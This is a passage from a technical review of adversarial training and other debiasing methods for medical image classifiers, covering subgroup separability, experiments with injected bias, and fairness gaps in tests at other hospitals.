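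Separate thresholds avoid the random changes. They suit "no finding", because these benchmarks suggest that networks rank patients about equally well within each racial group. If a network ranks patients less well in one group, thresholds alone can equalise both rates only by making decisions for the other group worse than necessary. Retraining may then be worthwhile, but the goal would be to improve the ranking in the group where it is poorer, which an adversary doesn't directly reward.

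An average gap of zero can also hide gaps in individual divisions of the data. For pneumonia, the gap after post-processing had a standard deviation of 6 points across the 20 divisions, so a typical division still had a gap of about 5 points, sometimes favouring one group and sometimes the other.

### Why papers on a single method look better

Papers that introduce a method usually report that it works, while benchmarks find little benefit from such methods. This difference is partly due to how the ordinary network used for comparison was trained. Tan and colleagues found that the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), its step size and the choice of pretrained weights all affect fairness as well as accuracy. A researcher who tunes these settings for a new method but uses standard ones for ordinary training will credit the new method with the benefits of tuning.

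The rule for choosing the final network can have the same effect. Zong and colleagues compared such rules on ordinary networks that differed only in their settings. Selecting for worst-group AUROC instead of overall AUROC significantly improved results for the worst-served group, with no significant loss overall. In a collection of about 300 CT scans for COVID-19, it raised the AUROC of the worst-served age group from 57 to 65. If a researcher selects the debiased network by its worst-group AUROC and the ordinary one by its overall AUROC, the debiased network can show a similar improvement even when the debiasing does nothing.

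Zhang and colleagues chose settings by the worst group's AUROC, which favoured weak adversarial penalties because strong ones lowered AUROC for every group. The selected networks did little to close the gaps in error rates, so the main comparison understates how far an adversary can equalise errors. The results at stronger penalties show how much accuracy equalising them further would lose.

How well a method appears to work also depends on the measure. The full method of Haupt and colleagues raised accuracy from 80.0% to 80.4% for men and from 75.4% to 76.4% for women. It raised AUROC for women but lowered it slightly for men. The gap between the sexes narrowed for false alarms and widened for missed pneumonia. Haupt and colleagues report all of these results, but a paper that reported only one could describe the same network as a success, a compromise or a failure.

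In small groups, large improvements can easily appear by chance. One collection in *MEDFAIR* has 420 eye images, and a fifth of them are used for testing. If the test set has the same rates as the whole collection, only about three of its images show glaucoma in a patient under 60. The gap in AUROC between age groups ranged from 25 to 45 points depending on the method, and moving a single patient in the ranking could change it noticeably.

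Results can vary a lot by chance even in a large collection. In the pneumonia networks of Marcinkevičs and colleagues, the 14-point gap before debiasing had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points across 20 splits of the data. With a standard deviation of 5, about a third of the splits should give a gap below 9 points or above 19. Two papers that each test one split could therefore report gaps that differ by a factor of two, even for the same method and hospital.

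Finally, testing on only one or two datasets can't show whether a method helps in general, because the same method can help on one dataset and do harm on another. On one collection of skin images, LAFTR cut the gap between the sexes from 3.3 points to 0.5 and raised the AUROC of the worse-served sex by nearly 3 points. On another, it widened the gap between skin types from 3.7 points to 8.0 and lowered the AUROC of the worst-served group by 4 points.

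## Experiments with biases of a known kind

The futility proof does not rule out a benefit from removing group information when the training data are biased but the test data are not. Researchers can create this situation by altering one group's training data in a known way and testing on unaltered data.

### Subgroup separability

The effect of such a bias on each group depends on whether the network can recognise the group. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) called this property subgroup separability. The paper measured it for eleven combinations of image collection and attribute, using the AUROC of a network trained to predict group membership from the image.

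| Collection | Sex | Age (under 60 or older) | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA (photographs of the retina) | 0.642 | 0.812 | |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 0.723 | 0.803 | |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions) | | | 0.891 |
| CheXpert | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

For an image x, the risk that a network learns is an average of the groups' risks, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to each group a:

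p(sick | x) = Σ p(sick | x, a) · p(a | x)

Suppose an ambiguous image carries a 60% risk of disease in each of two equally common groups, but a quarter of the sick patients in group 1 are wrongly labelled healthy. The labels then imply a risk of 45% in group 1 and 60% in group 0. At a threshold of 50%, a network that can distinguish the groups misses sick patients with this image only in group 1. A network that can't distinguish them estimates the risk at 52.5% in both groups and flags every patient with the image. If half of group 1's sick patients were mislabelled, the average would be 45%, and the second network would miss sick patients in both groups. Comparing the groups would not reveal this harm, because there would be no gap between them.

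Jones and colleagues relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. For each combination, they trained ten networks on these labels and ten on the original ones, then tested all of them against the original labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly in any combination with a separability below 0.9. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

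The six most separable combinations in the table all use chest X-rays from two very large collections, while the other five use photographs from much smaller ones. This weakens the comparison, because differences in image type or amount of data could explain part of the pattern.

### Blurred, missing and mislabelled patients

In their 2025 experiments, Jones and colleagues tested adversarial training on the same eleven combinations. The disadvantaged group was women, non-White patients, patients aged 60 or over, or people with darker skin. The researchers altered the training data for half of the sick patients in that group, in one of three ways that match the sources of bias in their causal model.

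| Source of bias | Alteration |
|---|---|
| Presentation | make the image less sharp |
| Prevalence | remove the patient |
| Annotation | label the patient healthy |

The experiments compared ordinary training with two adversarial methods, one marginal and one class-conditional. Each method was run five times on the unaltered data and five times on each altered version, for a total of 11 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 660 training runs. The experiments measured each group's accuracy on unaltered test images.

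When the training data were also unaltered, marginal adversarial training performed the same as or worse than ordinary training in both groups and in all eleven combinations. This agrees with the benchmarks on patients from the training hospitals. Performance fell furthest below that of ordinary training where separability was lowest.

In experiments that added bias to the training data, adversarial training helped the disadvantaged group mainly when images were blurred and the group was easy to recognise, and even then by a few percentage points at most. It helped little when patients were missing or mislabelled. When the group was hard to recognise, it did harm under all three biases, with some losses of more than 10 percentage points.

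Jones and colleagues measured the link with separability using Kendall's τ. Across all 55 pairs of the eleven combinations, τ is the share in which the more separable combination also did better under adversarial training, minus the share in which it did worse. Averaged over the three biases, τ was 0.600 for the unaltered group (p = 0.0099) and 0.564 for the disadvantaged group (p = 0.0165). A value of 0.600 means 44 pairs were in the expected order and 11 were not. The class-conditional method gave 0.673 and 0.600, respectively.

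These correlations mostly reflect how much harm adversarial training did, since its gains were small everywhere. They also have the same weakness as the 2023 comparison, because separability again varies with image type and collection size. The p-values were calculated as if the combinations were independent, although they come from only five collections.

The results also depend on the penalty weight. Jones and colleagues chose one strong enough that the adversary did no better than guessing the larger group, and used it for all eleven combinations. This ensured that the networks did not ignore the adversary. But a developer who saw accuracy collapse on a small collection of retinal photographs would reduce the weight, and at zero the loss of accuracy would disappear. The results therefore show how much accuracy the networks lose under a strong penalty, not the best result that adversarial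 training could achieve on each collection.

The difference between the three biases has a plausible explanation, though the experiments do not test it. In the blurred training data, only sick patients in the disadvantaged group have artificially blurred images, so blur predicts both disease and group. An ordinary network can learn to treat blur as a sign of disease, then miss sick patients in that group whose test images are sharp. Adversarial training discourages the use of blur because blur reveals the group.

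Hiding the group does not correct wrong labels in the same way. In the example with the ambiguous image, if half of group 1's sick patients are mislabelled, a network that hides the group learns a risk of 45% for everyone. It still misses the sick patients in group 1 and now also misses those in group 0.

### Overlap between group features and disease features

Jones and colleagues suggest that when an attribute is hard to predict, the features that reveal it may be entangled with the features of the disease, so removing one damages the other. Synthetic images allow a more direct test. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (*Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, 2023) generated 2,002 artificial brain scans in which the "disease" was a slight deformation of one region. A second deformation, marking group membership, appeared in 70% of the diseased scans and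 30% of the others. In one version, the marker was next to the disease region, and in another it was on the opposite side of the brain.

They tested an adversarial method called unlearning, which changes the shared network until a head that predicts the group performs at chance. They compared it with reweighing, which gives more weight to under-represented combinations of group and diagnosis. The table shows the gaps between the groups in percentage points, minus the gap in scans without any marker.

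| | True positive rate, marker near | True positive rate, marker far | False positive rate, marker near | False positive rate, marker far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.1 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 11.9 |
| Unlearning | 12.2 | 4.6 | 15.5 | 3.6 |
| Reweighing | 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

Unlearning worked much better when the marker was far from the disease region, as expected under the entanglement explanation. With the nearby marker, over half of the gap in true positive rates remained, even though the group head performed at chance. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the disease score still highlighted the marker, so the network was probably still using it. On scans with no marker, unlearning lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 79.3%.

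Reweighing nearly eliminated the gaps without removing any information. With the nearby marker, it lowered accuracy from 87.7% to 84.3%, but the marker had the same link to disease in the test scans as in the training scans, so relying on the marker improved test accuracy. The lower figure is close to the accuracy of ordinary networks on scans with no marker.

### Moderate and extreme differences in prevalence

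Other experiments found that adversarial training can help against a prevalence bias if the bias is extreme. *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) used training images from CheXpert in which sex was strongly correlated with pleural effusion. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.985 on test data with the same correlation, 0.805 on balanced data and 0.458 on data with the correlation reversed. The last figure is worse than chance, so the network was relying heavily on sex.

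An adversary improved on the ordinary network in both the balanced and the reversed test, but other methods did better in at least some respects. Rebalancing the training data raised the AUROC to 0.900 in the balanced test and 0.798 in the reversed test. A method that minimises the estimated mutual information between disease features and sex features reached 0.924 and 0.877. Müller and Berens likewise found that such remedies improved classification when the correlation in the training data was strong.

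The prevalence bias in the 660 runs was much milder. Removing half of a group's sick patients halves the odds of disease in that group, which would turn a prevalence of 30% into about 18%. Effusion label rates in MIMIC-CXR differ by a similar amount, at 27% for White patients and 17% for Black patients. The experiment in which adversarial training brought little benefit is therefore closer to ordinary hospital data than the one in which it helped. Brown and colleagues' age-biased effusion data, where gradient reversal halved the disparity, lie in between.

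### Biased labels and the choice of threshold

Mislabelling can also harm patients through the decision threshold, which an adversary on the representation does not control. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms. They defined groups by scanner manufacturer, which a network could identify perfectly. For one manufacturer at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the second-highest of four density categories as not dense. They then set one threshold for all images that gave a 10% false positive rate on the validation set.

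When the label errors affected images from Fujifilm scanners, which made up 2.7% of all images, the true positive rate for that group fell from 92% to 75%. The rates for the other groups barely changed. When the errors affected images from Hologic scanners, which made up 89%, the true positive rate for that group was 90% if the validation labels were correct and 52% if they contained the same errors as the training labels.

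Mislabelling one group had almost no effect when groups were assigned at random and the validation labels were correct. When the validation labels were biased, the true positive rate fell from about 91% to 83% in every group. Hiding group membership could not have prevented this drop, because the images contained no information about the randomly assigned groups.

### An adversary against biased outlines

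Parikh and colleagues (2026) tested gradient reversal directly against biased labels in image segmentation. Because the task was to outline a structure rather than classify an image, the results are only indirect evidence about diagnosis. The researchers measured the overlap between the predicted and true outlines as the area inside both divided by the area inside at least one.

The researchers shrank the training outlines for half of the women in a collection of face photographs. In a set of cell images, they tinted one group and gave it looser outlines. In a set of skin lesion images, they used looser outlines for half of those showing darker skin. The table gives the average overlap and the gap between groups, both in percentage points. The skin results are less certain because those images have no single verified outline.

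| Method | Faces, overlap / gap | Cells, overlap / gap | Skin lesions, overlap / gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.1 / 5.5 | 91.2 / 4.4 | 81.7 / 19.6 |
| Gradient reversal | 92.4 / 6.7 | 91.8 / 3.7 | 80.3 / 13.9 |
| Separate annotation style for each group | 96.8 / 0.5 | 91.8 / 3.6 | 85.8 / 6.7 |

Gradient reversal widened the gap for faces. For cells, it narrowed the gap slightly on this measure but widened it slightly on the Dice score, another common measure of overlap. The skin lesion gap shrank by nearly 6 points, but the average overlap also fell, so the outlines for lighter skin must have become less accurate.

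Applying the better-labelled group's annotation style to everyone worked much better for faces and skin lesions, but this required knowing which group had the better outlines. When the method inferred this from the training loss instead, the gap for faces was 4.2 points.

The study also shows that biased labels can make a model encode an attribute more strongly. As the share of women with shrunken outlines rose from none to all, the distance between the average representations of men and women grew from 7.5 to 19.0, although the photographs stayed the same. Strong encoding may therefore result from biased labels, and removing it does not correct the labels.

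Biased labels can also make a successful remedy look like a failure. The true gap for faces was 5.5 points after ordinary training and 0.5 points with separate annotation styles. Measured against the shrunken outlines, the gaps were 11.5 and 12.0 points.

### How closely injected bias resembles hospital data

Injected biases are simpler than those in hospital data because most of these experiments alter one thing at a time, often by choosing patients at random within a group. In hospitals, label errors may come from a less experienced radiologist at a centre that mainly serves one population, or from an older scanner that makes lesions harder to see. Several biases can affect the same patients, and label errors probably cluster in difficult cases. Stanley and colleagues tried to reflect this clustering in the mammogram study by mislabelling only a category close to the boundary between dense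 and not dense.

Blurring is a particularly rough substitute for a real difference in how disease looks. If one group is scanned later in the illness, as in an example from Jones and Glocker, its images differ in the extent of disease. An adversary can discourage the use of blur with little harm to diagnosis, but hiding the extent of disease would remove clinical information. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) suggests that hidden differences in presentation may be one reason methods for reducing bias fail on real data. The best result for adversarial training in the 660 runs may therefore not carry over to the real biases that blurring is meant to imitate.

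The injected bias may also be unrealistically large. No study has shown that half the sick patients in any racial group in these collections are mislabeled. The radiologist who checked "no finding" labels for Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in the labels' accuracy by race or sex. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker expect the bias already in the data to be smaller than the bias they added.

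That existing bias is also in the test labels, which these experiments treat as correct. A proper test would need biased training data and unbiased test data from real patients. As Jones and colleagues point out, such data are hard to find, and anyone who had an unbiased dataset could train on it and would not need to remove group information.

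## Tests at other hospitals

Even without unbiased test data, a developer can test a network at hospitals whose patients, machines and labels differ from those in the training data. This external test also reflects common practice, since many hospitals buy models developed elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a large external test on six collections of chest X-rays in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*.

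| Collection | Location | Images | "No finding" | Pleural effusion | Race recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | 20.0% | yes |
| CheXpert | Stanford, California | 222,792 | 10.0% | 38.6% | yes |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 34.9% | 5.9% | no |
| NIH | Bethesda, Maryland | 112,120 | 53.8% | 11.9% | no |
| SIIM | Bethesda, Maryland | 11,582 | | | no |
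| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | 41.2% | 7.5% | no |

They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four diagnoses, four attributes, six training methods, 12 settings per method and three random starting points. They used the other five collections for external tests. The diagnoses were "no finding", pleural effusion, pneumothorax and cardiomegaly. The attributes were age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. The six methods were ordinary training, DANN, CDANN, resampling, GroupDRO and a moving average of the network's weights, which does not take groups into account.

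Yang and colleagues defined the gap as the difference in underdiagnosis between two groups. They measured underdiagnosis by the false positive rate for "no finding" and, for the other diagnoses, by the share of sick patients missed. They compared patients over 80 with those aged 18 to 40, Black with White patients, women with men, and Black women with White men.

### Encoding and gaps in Boston

On Boston patients, the ordinary networks had gaps for all four attributes, as large as 30 points for age. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax. The squares of these correlations suggest that encoding accounts for between a third and two thirds of the variation in the gaps. In another set of networks that predicted 14 labels at once, the correlation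 was positive and significant for every combination of label and attribute.

These links are much stronger than those Brown and colleagues found in unaltered data, and later studies of frozen foundation models found no such pattern. Study design may explain part of the difference. Brown and colleagues varied only the strength of the adversary, whereas the networks in Boston also differed in step size and other settings, which can change encoding, accuracy and gaps together. Yang and colleagues discarded networks with an AUROC below 0.7, a looser limit than Brown and colleagues' 0.8, so levelling down could contribute more. The reported P values also imply only about 25 to 35 data points per correlation, although 216 networks were available for each pair of diagnosis and attribute.

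Several methods narrowed the gaps in Boston with little loss of AUROC. For cardiomegaly, ordinary networks had a 20-point gap between the oldest and youngest adults, and the best DANN and GroupDRO networks closed it with a similar AUROC. GroupDRO is not designed to remove group information, so closing this gap did not require removing information about age.

Yang and colleagues present such networks as points on a Pareto front, the set of networks with the smallest gap at each level of AUROC. A front drawn from 216 networks shows how the best of them perform, while the benchmarks that found little benefit mostly reported one selected network per method. *MEDFAIR* also measured gaps in AUROC, which were small to begin with.

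Smaller experiments on skin and eye images gave similar results. In 32,259 skin images, the gaps by age and sex were below 2 points, so there was little to correct. In 6,800 retinal photographs, the share of patients with missed retinopathy differed by 43 points between those aged 60 to 80 and those aged 18 to 40, but by only 3 points between the sexes. Debiasing narrowed these gaps with little loss of AUROC. Neither experiment covered race or included an external test.

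Differences in disease prevalence explained some of the X-ray gaps. When Yang and colleagues balanced the test patients by age, race and diagnosis, the racial gap for "no finding" and the age gap for cardiomegaly shrank. Significant gaps remained for other combinations of demographic attribute and diagnosis.

### What the smaller gaps cost

Networks with smaller error-rate gaps for "no finding" had larger differences in calibration between groups. Yang and colleagues measured calibration by the expected calibration error, the average distance between a network's scores and the share of positive patients at those scores. Across networks, the correlation between the error-rate gap and the calibration gap was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race combined. Networks with smaller error-rate gaps also had lower average precision and F1 scores, both of which depend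 on the share of positive results that are correct.

This pattern is consistent with the proofs that removal loses information, even though AUROC barely changed. In the earlier example, a younger patient had a 10% risk of effusion and an older patient with the same ambiguous shadow had a 26% risk. If the two age groups are the same size, a network that doesn't use age gives both patients a score of 18%.

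At a threshold of 15%, a network that uses age flags only the older patient, while one that ignores age flags both, which closes the gap. Patients within each age group keep their order, so the AUROC in each group stays the same. The overall AUROC can fall a little because the network that ignores age doesn't rank older patients above younger ones with the same shadow. The larger loss is that the score no longer matches either patient's risk, since 18% is wrong for both. At a threshold of 20%, the network that ignores age would flag neither patient, closing the gap by levelling down.

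The debiased networks may also retain more information about the group than the proofs assume. Yang and colleagues measured this information with a linear probe, but Parikh and colleagues later showed that nonlinear probes can still recover it from chest X-ray networks trained with DANN or CDANN.

### Fairness at home and elsewhere

A network's AUROC in Boston predicted its AUROC elsewhere well, but the same was not reliably true of its gap. For this comparison, Yang and colleagues merged the five external collections and checked whether networks with smaller gaps in Boston also had smaller gaps outside it, for each of the 16 pairs of diagnosis and attribute.

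| Correlation between gap in Boston and gap elsewhere | Pairs of diagnosis and attribute |
|---|---|
| Negative | 5 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 or higher | 8 |

The correlation varied widely. It was 0.98 for effusion and age, so the ranking of the networks hardly changed. It was −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, so the networks that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. For cardiomegaly and race, networks on the Pareto front in Boston were often no longer on it in the external data.

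Merging the collections makes the age results harder to interpret, because the hospitals' patients differ in age. If the merged set kept the collections in proportion, NIH supplied about 39% of the images of patients aged 18 to 40 but only 1% of those of patients over 80. The external age gap is therefore partly a comparison between hospitals. The race results avoid this problem only because all external images with a recorded race come from CheXpert.

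### Choosing a network before seeing the new hospital

A developer usually has to choose a network without data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing with only Boston data. They kept only networks whose overall AUROC was within 5% of the best ordinary network's. For each rule, they measured how much the chosen network's external gap exceeded the smallest external gap of any candidate.

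They repeated this in 42 settings, each a combination of an external collection, a diagnosis and an attribute. On average, choosing the network that encoded the attribute least gave a smaller external gap than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. They also compared the six training methods, using the network with the smallest Boston gap from each. DANN had the smallest average external gap.

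DANN's lead over CDANN is surprising in theory, because a change in prevalence breaks marginal invariance but not class-conditional invariance. Parikh and colleagues saw this when they trained on tabular data with equal prevalence and widened the difference in prevalence at test time. The parity gap of their marginal method grew from 2 to 19 points, while the equalized odds gap of their class-conditional method fell from 5 to 3. But class-conditional invariance is guaranteed to carry over only if sick patients look the same at both hospitals and healthy patients do too. That is unlikely here, because Yang and colleagues found significant differences in the images as well as in prevalence.

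### Why a small gap may not travel

A small gap between two groups' error rates at the hospital where a network was trained can come from two errors that cancel out. In the following invented example, with figures in percentage points, machines and labels create a gap, and the network's use of group information adds to it or subtracts from it.

| | Difference from machines and labels | Effect of using the group | Size of gap |
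|---|---|---|---|
| Network X, home hospital | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| Network Y, home hospital | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Network X, new hospital | 1 | −6 | 5 |
| Network Y, new hospital | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A developer who picks the network with the smallest gap at the home hospital would choose X, which uses the group to offset a difference specific to that hospital. Y uses the group less and does better at the new hospital. Among networks like these, fairness at home would correlate negatively with fairness at other hospitals, and picking the network with less group information would work better. But X would still be the better choice at another hospital where machines and labels again made a difference of 6 points. Networks that encode the group weakly can therefore do better on average across many hospitals without doing better at each one.

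Chance is another possible explanation. The smallest of many measured gaps is probably small partly because of which patients happened to be in the test set, and that luck does not carry over to a new hospital. Encoding may be a steadier measure because a probe's accuracy for sex or age uses every test patient, while an error-rate gap uses only the sick or only the healthy ones. Yang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

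Neither explanation makes weak encoding a guarantee, since no model can perform perfectly in every possible deployment setting, as Jones and Glocker point out.

### Breaking down an external gap

To locate the source of an external gap, Yang and colleagues split it into the gap at home and the change in each group's error rate:

gap_new = gap_home + (change in group 1 − change in group 2)

Their example is an ordinary network trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding" and then tested in Boston. At Stanford, the false positive rates of women and men differed by only 0.1 points, which was not significant. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men. If women's rate at Stanford was the higher one, the gap in Boston is

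0.1 + (3.9 − 0.8) = 3.2 points

The network wrongly cleared 39 more of every 1,000 women with a labelled disease than at Stanford, and 8 more of every 1,000 such men. An audit at Stanford would have found nothing to correct, and a method that removed the entire gap between women and men there would have removed at most 0.1 points of the 3.2-point gap outside Stanford.

The formula is an identity, so it shows which group's results changed but not why. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, links the change to a shift in the network's operating point, meaning its combination of true and false positive rates at the chosen threshold. "No finding" is also four times as common in MIMIC-CXR as in CheXpert, which suggests that the two hospitals differ in their patients, their reports or both. If a shift in scores caused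 most of the gap, new thresholds for women and men in Boston might have closed it without retraining.

Across a wider set of diagnoses and attributes, unequal changes between hospitals were again a major part of the external gap. An adversary could reduce these changes if they arise because a shortcut stops working at the new hospital, but it has no direct way to reduce them if, for instance, the new hospital labels one group's images less accurately.

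### The strength of the case for DANN

The external evidence on race is limited. Only eight of the 42 settings involve race, either alone or combined with sex, and all eight are among the 16 from CheXpert. The other 34 concern age or sex. If DANN narrowed the gap by 2 points in each of those 34 and widened it by 5 points in each of the eight, the average gap would still narrow by 0.7 points. The published comparison gives the average but not the number of settings in which DANN did worse than ordinary training.

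The P values make the result look more certain than it is. The reported value for DANN against ordinary training is 1.86 × 10⁻¹¹⁷. Yang and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times, calculated each method's average result in every resample, and applied a rank test to the two sets of 1,000 averages. This test treats each resample as a new observation, so drawing more resamples shrinks the P value. With the same patients, networks and overlap between the methods, but only 100 resamples, it would be about 10⁻¹³.

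Working backwards from the P values shows how much the results overlap. With 1,000 resamples on each side, they imply the following shares.

| Comparison | Reported P value | Share of random pairs in which the first does better |
|---|---|---|
| DANN against ordinary training | 1.86 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ | about 80% |
| Lowest probe accuracy against smallest home gap | 9.60 × 10⁻⁹⁴ | about 76% |
| Lowest probe AUROC against smallest home gap | 1.95 × 10⁻¹² | about 59% |

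If the resamples for the two methods were independent, 80% would correspond to a P value of roughly 0.2 in a one-sided test. Comparing both methods on the same resamples could give stronger evidence, but the rank test does not pair the results. The two encoding rules differ only in how they score the probe, so the drop from 76% to 59% also suggests that the advantage of choosing by encoding is sensitive to the scoring method.

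More resampling cannot make up for the small number of hospitals. All the networks in this comparison were trained on data from one Boston hospital, and two of the five external collections come from Bethesda. The settings within a collection share many patients, so the 42 settings amount to far fewer than 42 independent tests.

The benefit also seems modest. In *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, an MIT news report on the study, Trafton describes the adversarial networks as only "slightly" fairer on new patients than networks trained for the worst-served group. The average gap could also have shrunk through levelling down, because a network could meet the limit on overall AUROC and still miss more disease in the better-served group.

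### Later external tests

In *AdFair-CLIP*, Yi, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later test of an adversary across hospitals. They trained networks on pairs of X-rays and radiology reports, with an adversary trained to predict race or sex from the image and text representations together. They then froze the image network, trained a linear disease classifier on 10% of the labelled CheXpert images, and tested it on 450 CheXpert images balanced by race and sex. The table compares their method with the same kind of network trained without an adversary (CLIP), and gives equalized odds gaps in percentage points.

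| Hospital that supplied the X-rays and reports | Race, CLIP / adversarial | Sex, CLIP / adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford (CheXpert) | 16.1 / 8.7 | 7.0 / 5.1 |
| Boston (MIMIC-CXR) | 11.7 / 8.2 | 10.6 / 9.0 |

The adversary narrowed the gaps in both cases, and AUROC rose slightly. For race, the average improvement across five fairness measures fell from 44% to 32% when the network came from the other hospital.

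This was only partly an external test, because the disease classifier was trained on Stanford labels, a step that would not happen at a hospital installing a finished model. The test set was also small. If it was evenly balanced, each racial group had about 30 images of each disease, so one image would change a true positive rate by more than 3 percentage points. Yi and colleagues also required each image to show only one of the five diseases, which excludes many hospital patients.

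Two other recent papers report no test of an adversary at a second hospital. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) included adversarial training in a comparison on CheXpert, but their external results, on MIMIC-CXR, are for a different method. They froze the backbone, replaced its last layer with a large set of small decision trees, and repeatedly added the training images with the least certain predictions. This narrowed the gaps by sex, age and race at both hospitals while retraining about 20,000 parameters instead of 8 million. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) describes a way of removing signs of an attribute from the images, but it covers only the NIH collection and leaves tests at other sites to future work.

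A hospital could instead apply an adversary to an imported model, using data from its own patients. Tohyama, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-View Echocardiographic Embedding for Accessible AI Development*, tried something close to this with heart ultrasound. They used 7,169 examinations from one Boston hospital to train a small network that combines the representations of a larger foundation model, itself trained on more than 12 million pairs of videos and reports. They tested gradient reversal at five strengths, including zero, and it did not clearly make race harder to predict. Stronger settings made sex somewhat harder to predict but substantially worsened diagnosis.

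The differences in AUROC between racial groups did not shrink either (P = 0.622 for a change). There may have been too few patients to detect a change, since only 18.5% of those with a recorded race were Black. Tohyama and colleagues had no patients from a second hospital.

### Prospective tests and clinical use

All of these studies are retrospective: researchers ran the networks on images that hospitals had already collected. A prospective test would follow new patients while doctors use the model, and could count the diagnoses each group receives. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published prospective test of an adversarially trained medical image classifier, or account of a hospital using one. Such a model could still be in use, since a company could sell one without disclosing how it was trained.

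Evidence of this kind is scarce for other remedies too. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of networks that recognise standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested the network at another centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Eleven checked for differences between groups of mothers, and none tested a remedy prospectively. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a broader review, concludes that a chest X-ray method that reduced gaps across several datasets still needs prospective testing in clinical practice.

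Good retrospective results at several hospitals would not be enough to show that a model will be fair in practice. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* notes that patient populations change over time and that doctors may distrust a system whose performance varies between groups. If doctors overrule a model more often for some patients than for others, care will not be equal even if the model's error rates are the same across groups.

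Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation of clinical AI models and relied on the developer's own assessment. They recommend that hospitals monitor error rates and patient outcomes in each group for as long as a model is in use. Haoran Zhang, one of the lead authors, told Trafton that hospitals should test any outside model on their own patients and, where they have enough data, train their own.
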